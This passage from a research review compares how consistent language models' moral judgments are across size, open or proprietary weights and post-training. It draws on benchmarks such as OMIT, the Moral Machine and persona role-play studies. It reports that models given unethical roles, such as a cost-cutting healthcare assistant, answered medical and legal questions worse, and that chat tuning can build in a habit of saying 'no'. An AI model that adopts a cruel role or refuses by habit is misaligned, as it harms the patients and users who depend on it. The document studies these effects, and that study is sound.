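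The difference between clear and ambiguous scenarios is more dependable than any ranking of models in this study. All twelve models have a higher average in the clear scenarios, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases. A survey with mostly clear scenarios will therefore make every model look more consistent.

### Twenty-five stable measurements out of thirty

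*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 chat-tuned models how far they agreed with nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for people. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, such as a duty to give away money one doesn't need, and four concern instrumental harm, such as accepting the deaths of innocent people if this saves more lives overall. The models reasoned before answering on a scale from 1 to 7, and each answered every statement ten times under six sets of instructions, some of which reversed the scale.

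Marraffini and colleagues tested 15 models on two topics and judged 25 of the 30 measurements stable enough to interpret. The other five all came from open-weight models: both topics for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, and instrumental harm for the smaller Falcon, the 8-billion Llama 3 and the 34-billion Yi. This is weak evidence for the claim about proprietary models. Four of the nine open models failed on at least one topic, and none of the six proprietary models did, but if ownership made no difference, four failing models picked at random from the 15 would all be open about 9% of the time.

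Model size does not consistently predict which models fail, either. The larger Llama 3 was stable where the smaller one was not, but the 6-billion-parameter Yi passed one topic that the 34-billion-parameter Yi failed.

Marraffini and colleagues set the limit for stability by looking at a histogram. The limit falls in a clear gap between the widest spread they accepted, with a standard deviation of 1.85, and the narrowest they rejected, with one of 2.28. A bigger problem than the choice of limit is that the published standard deviations pool the answers to all the statements on a topic. A model that always answered 1 to two of the statements on harm and always answered 7 to the other two would have a standard deviation of 3, the largest possible, without ever changing an answer. A model may therefore have been rejected because its answers differed between statements, even if its answer to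 each statement was consistent.

### Closeness to human choices

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. For *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto put dilemmas of the same kind to 52 models, giving most of them 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios. They then estimated how strongly each of nine features, such as age or species, affected whom the model spared. An effect of 0.6 for species, roughly the human figure, corresponds to sparing humans 80% of the time and pets 20% when the two are in conflict. With $m_k$ as the model's effect for feature $k$ and $h_k$ as the human one, the distance between them is

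$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Proprietary models were statistically significantly closer to people than open ones, with a median distance of 0.9 against 1.2. But the difference disappeared for open models with more than 10 billion parameters, which also had a median of 0.9. The authors concluded that size matters more than ownership. Larger open models tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance.

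Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Distance $D$ fell with size $S$ roughly as

$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

so a model ten times larger tends to be about 21% closer to the human pattern. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. The fitted law accounts for half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale), which leaves plenty of room for exceptions. In the earlier study, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, versions 3 and 3.1, had distances of 0.8 and 1.6, and the 1-billion Llama 3.2 was closer to people than the 3-billion one.

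Takemoto found that models that reason at length before answering gave answers closer to people's than standard models of the same size did, mainly when the models were small. His fitted coefficients imply a distance about 30% smaller at 1 billion parameters, 9% smaller at 100 billion, and no smaller at around 550 billion.

Both studies compare average tendencies over thousands of different scenarios. Neither rewords a scenario to see whether the model changes its answer, so neither is evidence of stability. Suppose a model chooses at random, sparing the human rather than the pet 80% of the time. It would match the human effect for species exactly, but it would give two different answers 32% of the time when asked the same question twice. A model that always spared the human would never change its answer, but its effect of 1.0 would be further from the human one. GPT-4 came close to this,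 with effects above 0.9 for species and for the number of lives saved.

The distance measure can even favour a model with no preferences. A model that tossed a fair coin in every scenario would show zero effect for every feature. Its distance, calculated from the rounded human values in the 2025 article, would be between 1.1 and 1.2, about the same as the median open model's.

Takemoto also reports that large models differ less from one another in how far their answers are from people's, and he interprets this as more reliable moral judgment. But this could happen even if every large model often gave contradictory answers. He acknowledges that the pattern might reflect either shared values or greater internal consistency, and that his data cannot show which.

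Even the trend towards human answers depends on the questionnaire. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* partly supports it, since its larger models came closer to ordinary people's views on impartial beneficence. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a questionnaire about values such as loyalty and fairness, larger and more capable models from every major provider were further from the average answers of US adults. Its author calls the results preliminary because the sample of questions and responses was small.

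### The same reasoning for every dilemma

Some researchers regard too much consistency as a warning sign. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Other language models then sorted the 13 models' explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through following society's rules (stage 4), to acting on universal principles (stage 6).

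About 86% of the explanations fell into stages 5 and 6, compared with an estimated 20% for human adults. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. The authors report an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement across repeated ratings) above 0.90 for every model. Larger models scored slightly higher, but size accounted for only 5% of the variation.

Kasat and colleagues call this uniformity anomalous because people reason at different stages depending on what is at stake and how familiar the problem is. A model that argues from universal principles about both a broken promise and a sinking lifeboat may not be responding to the problem at all. The researchers suggest that post-training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. They also cite models that explained their choices in the language of higher stages but made choices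 typical of lower ones.

The observation is useful, but they overstate it when they describe the models as giving identical outputs to different inputs. A stage describes the style of a justification. One model could defend stealing the drug by appeal to the right to life, another could condemn it by appeal to a universal duty not to steal, and both might count as stage 6. Uniform stages therefore don't show whether a model would keep its verdict if someone reworded the dilemma. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), several leading models gave significantly inconsistent moral judgments across similar scenarios even when the prompt held them to a single ethical school.

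The scoring is also open to doubt. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward in post-training, as the authors admit, and the judges were themselves chat-tuned models that might have given high scores to the same vocabulary. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the shares for the six stages imply an average of 5.12, while the averages listed for the 13 models have a mean of 5.38.

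### Does keeping the weights private matter?

Whether a model is proprietary or open seems to matter less when the open models in the comparison are chat-tuned or large. In the 24-model survey, proprietary models had an advantage of between 2 and 8 points over open chat-tuned models, and in the Moral Machine data they had no advantage over open models above 10 billion parameters. Many of the open models in older surveys were small, so an average over all of them mostly reflects the small ones.

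Some newer proprietary models are more consistent than open ones, but not all are. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente gave 15 models 100 characters to play and had each character rate the same 30 moral questions ten times. Their robustness score is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 108, so its average standard deviation was less than 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The OpenAI models scored between 10 and 14. The open DeepSeek and Llama models scored between 3 and 5, and the proprietary Grok 4 scored no better, at 3.3.

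The company that made the model explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of these scores, and model size had no systematic effect. Being proprietary therefore doesn't explain Claude's steadiness well, because the proprietary models include both the steadiest in the study and some of the least steady. The scores also measure consistency only under exact repetition at a temperature of 0.1, so they don't show how the models respond to new wording.

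*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested consistency under rewording in three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5). Each model judged ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off or at its lowest setting. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs in both modes, and only Qwen3.5 matched on all ten in both. These results don't suggest that open models are less consistent, but the test was unlikely to detect a modest gap, because nine matches out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%.

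Undisclosed model sizes make the gap between proprietary and open models harder to interpret, because outside researchers can't compare a proprietary model with an open one that they know is the same size. Takemoto had to use published estimates for the sizes of proprietary models. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto left those models out of their analysis of size, and Marraffini and colleagues say that undisclosed sizes prevented them from taking their own analysis of size further.

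A company can also place its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, and outsiders usually cannot read them. If a model seems consistent, the cause might be an instruction to be cautious on moral topics rather than its training. With a downloaded model, the researcher controls the whole prompt. These surveys do not measure the effect of hidden instructions.

Proprietary models can also change without notice. Scherrer and colleagues warned that models might change during their survey, and they could only record the time of each query. In the Moral Machine results, one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of 0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. GPT-4, by contrast, barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024. If a service switched from one Gemini version to the next, its users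 could have received opposite advice on the same question. A test that finishes before the update cannot detect this change, whereas a downloaded copy of an open model keeps the same weights for as long as its owner wants.

### What a correlation across models cannot show

Takemoto's law describes how models of different sizes differ, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer enlarged one model and changed nothing else. Companies that can afford larger models can usually also afford more data and more careful post-training, and any of the three could bring a model closer to human choices.

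Statistical controls remove only some of this confounding. Takemoto controlled for release date, reasoning mode and model family, and the relationship with size remained. But his families are DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other", which groups GPT and Claude with unrelated models, and his analysis has no separate term for ownership or for the kind or amount of post-training. Costa and colleagues also cannot isolate the effect of post-training. They infer from the large differences between companies that it determines robustness, but companies also differ in their training text and in the software that serves their models.

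The number of models can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 75 configurations include successive versions of DeepSeek V3, and some models appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Such closely related configurations share much of their training, and sometimes all of their weights, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Comparisons within one family use far fewer models, but they rule out more alternative explanations.

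## Small and large models of the same family

Models in the same family usually come from the same developer and share a design and most of their training text. If a small and a large model from one family differ in consistency, size is more likely to be the cause than it would be if we compared a small Llama with a large Claude. But developers rarely train small and large models in exactly the same way.

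The Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much training can differ between small and large models. Qwen (2025) trained models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, in the same three stages of text prediction. The 32-billion and 235-billion models then went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and more than twenty general tasks. The team made the models of 14 billion parameters and below by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, because this needs less computation. The small model first trained on the large model's replies. It then generated its own replies, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the large model.

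Comparing the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 32-billion one therefore varies post-training as well as size. Distillation may also hide an effect of size, because the small model has learned to copy a larger model's answers. Models in other families also differ in more than size. Google trained the 27-billion Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 12-billion version on 12 trillion. Researchers may also run the models differently. In the study of moral stages by Kasat and colleagues, Qwen3 models had both the lowest average stage (5.00, for the 32-billion model) and the highest (6.00, for the 235-billion one), but the larger model was a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering.

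### The same outcome by acting or by doing nothing

The most direct evidence on size and moral consistency comes from the OMIT benchmark. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model prefers the same outcome when it must act to bring it about as when it must refrain from acting. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and it is suffering on the road. A friend who knows how to put it down humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must answer yes or no to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer". In the second version, the friend is about to do it anyway, and the model must decide whether to stop them.

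| Friend waiting | Friend about to act | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Frame-consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Frame-consistent |
| No | No | Goes on suffering, then dies quickly | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly, then goes on suffering | Action bias |

If $n_{NN}$ is the number of dilemmas with "no" to both versions, and so on for the other pairs, the three rates over $n$ dilemmas are

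$$\text{OBR}=\frac{n_{NN}}{n},\qquad \text{ABR}=\frac{n_{YY}}{n},\qquad \text{FCR}=\frac{n_{YN}+n_{NY}}{n}$$

for omission bias, action bias and frame consistency. They always add up to 1.

The dilemmas come from the 680 ambiguous scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote for their survey of 28 models. GPT-5 rewrote them as pairs, under the rule that the person about to act must never be the decision-maker's superior, because a model might otherwise say "no" out of deference. This gave 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair five times, as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 pairs on which at least one of these simulated philosophers consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

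The selection made the test harder. Across the eight models in the main experiment, omission bias averaged about 0.30 on the selected pairs and 0.17 on random samples from all 657, so the rates below apply to contested dilemmas. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent rate | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 77% |
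| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | 42% |

In all three open-weight families, the larger model is more consistent by a wide margin, and the 95% Wilson intervals for the two models' frame-consistent rates don't overlap. This is much stronger evidence than the 24-model survey provides, where most pairs differed by only a few vignettes.

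A model can get a frame-consistent rate near 0.44 by chance. If it ignored the outcomes and said "no" with probability $q$ to every question, its two answers would differ, and so count as consistent, with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half. Given their actual shares of "no" answers, the small Gemma and Llama models would score about 0.35 and 0.40 this way, and they did only slightly better. The large Llama model scored 0.844, against a chance level of 0.50.

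Omission bias is a poor measure of consistency on its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of two closed models in the main experiment, had the lowest omission bias of the eight models but by far the highest action bias, so two of the open models were more consistent overall. GPT-4o-mini, the other closed model, behaved like the small open models. Its larger relative GPT-4o, one of five models in a supplementary test, had a frame-consistent rate of 0.853. Lee and colleagues don't present the two GPT models as a size comparison, but the gap between them is nearly as large as the one between the Llama models. In the same supplementary test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.817, about the same as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

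Answering "no" twice arguably isn't always a contradiction. Someone may think it wrong to order the deer's death but believe they have no duty to prevent it, and people generally judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The frame-consistent rate measures whether a model's answers favor the same outcome, which is only one kind of moral consistency. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either action or inaction is morally superior. They also decline to call their result a scaling law, because training data and post-training may contribute to it, and they tested only one model as large as 70 billion parameters.

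Lee and colleagues repeated the test with four other prompts, which asked the models to think step by step, argue against their first answer, imagine the reversed situation, or state a moral principle before deciding. In every family, the larger model remained more consistent under every prompt, but the size of the gap changed. Stating a principle first raised the small Gemma model's consistency rate from 0.440 to 0.628. With the same prompt, the small Llama model said "no" to both versions of 90% of the dilemmas, and its rate fell to 0.104.

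### Six sizes on questions with known answers

Three pairs of models are too few to show whether consistency rises steadily with size. The best evidence on this comes from outside ethics. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reworded factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, including six sizes of Qwen3. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and judged that the two questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases. The models answered in their own words, with no random sampling.

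The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the model's most common answer across all the wordings. For the factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, answers count only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. The last column gives the simple mean of the four published rates.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
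|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.7% |

The average roughly halves between the smallest model and the 14-billion-parameter one, then stops falling. Qwen's post-training also changes at that last step, from distillation to the full procedure, so it is hard to tell whether size has stopped helping or distillation gave the 14-billion model an advantage. The first five models were all distilled, so the decline among them is better evidence for an effect of size.

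On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smallest model looks the most consistent, but it got none of them right. Every wrong answer falls into the same category, so a model that is always wrong can look perfectly consistent even if its answers differ.

At 32 billion parameters, rewording a question still often changes the grade a model's answer receives. On TruthfulQA, 26% of the questions got at least two different grades across their wordings, and on SimpleQA 35% did. The shares were lower on the mathematics benchmarks, at 16% on GSM8K and 12% on MATH-500. Letting the models reason at length improved accuracy and consistency, but some inconsistency remained.

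Part of this trend comes from larger models getting more answers right, and that part should mostly not carry over to contested moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 63% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. If a model is right 63% of the time, one of two independent attempts would be right and the other wrong in 47% of cases. At 94% accuracy, this would happen in only 11% of cases.

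### Triage and hostile roles

Some ethical questions have an agreed answer. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (Sam and Vavekanand, 2024) used 87 practice cases written to train doctors for disasters with many casualties. The model had to sort each patient into one of four groups, from lightly injured to dead or beyond saving, and the training material gave the correct group.

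With the original wording of the groups, the larger model did better in all three families: GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 3 Haiku, and Mixtral beat Mistral. Only the GPT difference was tested directly, and it was statistically significant. Size did not predict results across families. Over three wordings of the groups, Haiku did about as well as GPT-4 and significantly better than GPT-3.5, which Sam and Vavekanand take to be much larger than Haiku. But the companies didn't publish these sizes, and the article lists Haiku at about 20 billion parameters in one place and 70 billion in another.

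These are scores for correct answers, so they don't measure consistency directly. A further experiment comes closer, because it tests whether the models still give good answers under pressure. Sam and Vavekanand told the models to play unethical characters, such as a healthcare assistant trained to cut costs at the patients' expense. They used both the triage cases and questions that GPT-4 had written from Austrian medical law.

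On the legal questions, the larger model in a class did not always do better. Without a role, GPT-4 did slightly but not significantly better than GPT-3.5. The published coefficients imply that when both played the healthcare assistant, GPT-4's odds of a correct answer were about a third of GPT-3.5's. The estimates for the other two classes also favor the smaller model in this role, but by less. However, the official legal answers are an unreliable standard. Five law students who rated a sample of 12 questions judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous 43% of the time.

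### Smaller models that repeat themselves more exactly

The clearest result against an effect of size also involves roles. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* gives each model a robustness score, which is higher when the model's ratings of the 30 moral questions vary less across repeated answers in the same character.

| Series | Smallest model | Largest model |
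|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 92.0 | 107.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash) | 27.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, full) | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Only the Gemini and GPT-4o differences are more than twice their standard error, and in both cases the smaller model gives more consistent answers. The sizes only rank the models within each series.

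Costa and colleagues also measured susceptibility, or how far a model's ratings move when it changes character. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the model's average rating of question $q$ in character $p$,

$$S=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_p$ is the standard deviation across characters. Susceptibility rose by 0.056 points for each step up in size, on a rating scale from 0 to 5, but a trend this strong could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Grok went the other way. A high score isn't a fault here, because the model was asked to play different people and should answer differently as each. It would become one if a larger model's skill at playing a part also made it easier to lead into playing a cruel one, as may have happened to GPT-4 in the medical law test.

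Whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini is more consistent depends on the test. GPT-4o-mini repeats its ratings more exactly, and in the 24-model survey it changed its answer on slightly fewer vignettes, but GPT-4o does far better on OMIT. These results are compatible because OMIT penalises a habit of saying "no", which makes a model inconsistent about outcomes but is easy to repeat when the same question is asked again.

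### Why size might help

One explanation for the OMIT results is that larger models are better at recognising when two descriptions concern the same case. This fits what happened when Lee and colleagues told the models to think step by step. The gap in frame consistency between the two sizes shrank from 22 points to 6 for Gemma, from 39 to 21 for Llama and from 18 to 9 for Qwen. Small models may need to write out a comparison of outcomes that large models can make without doing so. The Llama result is weaker support than it looks, though, because the gap shrank partly as the large model's own rate fell from 0.844 to 0.748.

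Alternatively, larger models may have weaker habits of choosing a particular word or position. This seems to account for part of the improvement in Gemma and Llama, where the share of "no" answers falls by 14 and 19 points respectively. It can't account for much of the improvement in Qwen3.5, where omission bias and action bias both fall even though the share of "no" answers hardly changes between the two sizes. The position of the options can't explain the trend in Qwen3 either, because Faghih and colleagues' questions had no options.

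Larger models can still favor particular letters or words. In ambiguous scenarios, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly chose an option by its letter. In OMIT, "no" always means inaction, so a bias toward the word looks the same as a bias toward doing nothing. Adding a version that asks "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would distinguish the two, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

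Larger models may give more consistent answers simply because they favour one option more strongly. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of option A by 0.5 in two models. A model that favoured A by 55% to 45% drops to 43% and changes its answer, while a model that favoured A by 90% to 10% drops to 85% and keeps it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, as this explanation predicts, that edits were more likely to change a model's verdict on dilemmas where its verdicts varied more between identical runs. This held for all four models they tested. They compared dilemmas within each model, so their result shows that weaker preferences make verdicts easier to change, but not that smaller models have weaker preferences.

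Open-weight models would allow a direct test. Researchers could pick dilemmas on which a small and a large model start out equally confident, reword them, and compare how far each model's answer probabilities move. If the large model's probabilities move less, it is less sensitive to wording. If both models' probabilities move equally far, the large model's steadier answers on other dilemmas come from its greater confidence.

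## Base and chat-tuned versions of the same model

A base model and its chat-tuned version have the same size and the same text-prediction training, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how researchers prompted them. The results conflict. In the 24-model survey, the chat-tuned version changed fewer answers than the base version in all six matched pairs. Moore and colleagues concluded that the base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi are more consistent than the chat-tuned ones. The two research teams counted different things, which may explain much of the disagreement.

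### From Thanksgiving to euthanasia

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about public issues in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Some topics were controversial, such as euthanasia, and others were not, such as Thanksgiving. Including rewordings and translations, the dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics. Without the translations, it has 3,793 questions on 180 topics.

The study measured four kinds of consistency: whether a model takes the same side when a question is reworded, when it gets a related question on the same topic, when it reads the question in another language, and when it writes arguments about the question instead of picking an option. For comparison, 84 people answered several related questions on a US topic, and 81 others answered several rewordings of the same question.

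The conflict is clearest in the results for related English questions on US topics. A score of zero means identical answers, and a score of about 0.46 means a complete reversal.

| | Mean inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, chat-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

By this measure, the chat-tuned Llama 3 is about 60% more inconsistent than the base version. Its inconsistency scores also vary far more between topics. It scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. The figure for people is probably too high to compare directly with the models'. People could only pick an answer, so any change counted as a complete reversal, whereas a model's probabilities can shift slightly.

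When questions were reworded, the base versions were again more consistent for every model except Llama 3, whose chat-tuned version was more consistent, according to a chart caption in the article. A sentence in the main text gives the difference as 33% but reverses its direction, though it still contrasts Llama 3 with "all other chat models". If the caption is right, chat tuning made Llama 3 more consistent across rewordings but less consistent across related questions. Of the two tests, rewording is closer to what Delaflor and colleagues did.

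Related questions don't always call for the same answer. The euthanasia set asks whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and also whether people could misuse it if it were legal. Many people would say yes to both, but the scoring counts the first "yes" as support for euthanasia and the second as opposition. Sensible answers to the women's rights questions, such as those on equal pay and workplace discrimination, rarely conflict in this way. A model with a definite and sensible view on every question could therefore score badly for consistency on euthanasia and well on women's rights, which is the pattern the chat-tuned Llama 3 shows. Moore and colleagues expected less consistency across questions on a topic than across rewordings of one question, since someone might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally.

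The prompts also differed. All the base models, but not all the chat-tuned ones, saw a worked example, "Is this a question?" with "yes" as the chosen answer. The base models needed it to answer in the right format. It may have pulled their answers in a common direction, although the researchers shuffled the order of the options to limit such effects.

### How an undecided model can look consistent

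Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to the options, while the 24-model survey compared the answers the models wrote. Which model looks more consistent can depend on the method used.

Suppose a base model splits 55–45 between options A and B on one wording of a question and 48–52 on another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two splits is about 0.004 bits, close to the minimum of zero. But someone who asked both versions would get two different answers about half the time, because the model picks each option about half the time on either wording.

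Suppose a chat-tuned model answers ten questions, giving its preferred option a probability of 97% each time. Rewording the questions leaves nine of these probabilities unchanged but lowers the tenth to 3%. The divergence is zero for the nine unchanged questions and 0.81 bits for the tenth, so the average is 0.08 bits, more than twenty times the base model's. Yet if someone asked each question once in each wording, the two answers would differ only about 15% of the time.

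The formula affects how large the gap looks. The maximum of 0.46 that Moore and colleagues give fits the square root of each distribution's divergence from the central one, calculated with natural logarithms, but not a divergence measured in bits. Taking the square root makes small shifts count for more relative to large ones. On that scale, the base model in the example scores 0.025 and the chat-tuned one 0.041. The chat-tuned model still looks worse, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of more than twenty.

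The same calculation shows that the published average of 0.12 for the base Llama 3 reveals little about its answers. On a pair of questions, a model could score 0.12 by moving from 67–33 to 33–67, which reverses its preference, or from 99–1 to about 82–18, which leaves its preference intact.

Indecision may explain the base Llama 3's low scores, but a fairly confident base model could have produced the same ones. The article's appendix shows that the models put most of their probability on the option letters, but it does not tabulate how the base models divided that probability between the letters. The ranges in the table are consistent with indecision. A model whose splits stay near the middle and vary slightly would score low on every topic but seldom zero, as the base version did. A score of 0.45 is possible only if the model is nearly certain of opposite answers.

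Probabilities are useful because, as Moore and colleagues point out, they distinguish a model that is evenly split every time from one that is certain of A one time and certain of B the next. Someone studying a model's values would want to know which it is, but a user who sees a single answer can't rely on either model.

### How post-training sharpens answers

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, an effect researchers call sharpening. This can make a model repeat the same answer more often even when the question requires no judgement. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) shows this with models that had to choose a number from a range such as 1 to 30. In every pair of base and instruction-tuned models tested, the tuned version's choices were less varied, and sometimes it chose the same number every time. The favourite number differed between models and could not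 be predicted from the base model's probabilities. Because no number was better than another, the tuned models' greater consistency did not reflect better choices.

The effect can be followed through training in OLMo-2, because its developer released a version from each stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can pick answers at random in given proportions. It measured the error as total variation distance, which is 0 when the model's proportions match the target and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The researchers also moved a model's weights gradually from the base version towards the tuned one, and the probability of its most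 common answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

The usual method of reinforcement learning helps to explain this. It rewards preferred replies but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore describes post-training as redistributing probability within the distribution the base model already has. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

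$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

With two options, this adds $(r_A-r_B)/\beta$ to the log-odds of A. If graders prefer A under both wordings of a question, training moves both splits toward A. But sharpening can also work like a lower temperature, which multiplies the log-odds and strengthens every existing preference. A calculation with the base model from the example shows that these two processes affect consistency very differently.

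| | Original wording | New wording | Answers differ when the original is asked twice | Answers differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55–45 | 48–52 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 added to the log-odds of A | 96–4 | 95–5 | 8% | 9% |
| Log-odds multiplied by 10 | 88–12 | 31–69 | 21% | 65% |

In the second row, the new wording shifts the log-odds exactly as much as it did before tuning, but the model now favours A so strongly that the shift rarely changes its answer. In the third row, the model repeats its answer more reliably on the original wording, but rewording the question is also more likely to change that answer. Neither change requires a better understanding of the dilemma.

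Both would count as improvements on a repeatability test, so a study of base and chat-tuned models needs to report the noise floor alongside the flip rate. The 24-model survey has no noise floor, but the lower change rates of its chat-tuned models look more like the second row than the third.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning steadily narrowed the distribution of the first token in a reply, which is often the answer in a multiple-choice test. The narrowing came mainly from training examples with high rewards, so a model may become much more certain about the kinds of question for which its answers earned high rewards than about others. This could contribute to the uneven scores of the chat-tuned Llama 3. Moore and colleagues could not determine the cause of those scores because the model's training data is not public.

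Sharpening may also explain part of the apparent effect of size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning reduces entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, and makes models worse at predicting text. Both effects were greater in larger models. In the 24-model survey, larger models had lower change rates on average only if they were chat-tuned. Stronger sharpening in larger models could produce this pattern even if their views were no steadier, although the entropy study measured text in general, not answers to moral dilemmas.

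A chat-tuned model predicts the next token with more certainty in some contexts than in others. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter chat-tuned Llama 3.1 had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text without the chat format. A test that presents a dilemma as plain text, so that base and chat-tuned models get identical prompts, may therefore make the chat-tuned model look much less certain than it is in chat.

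### A habit of answering "no"

Chat tuning can also give a model a habit that makes its moral answers contradictory. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

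The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people on dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did.

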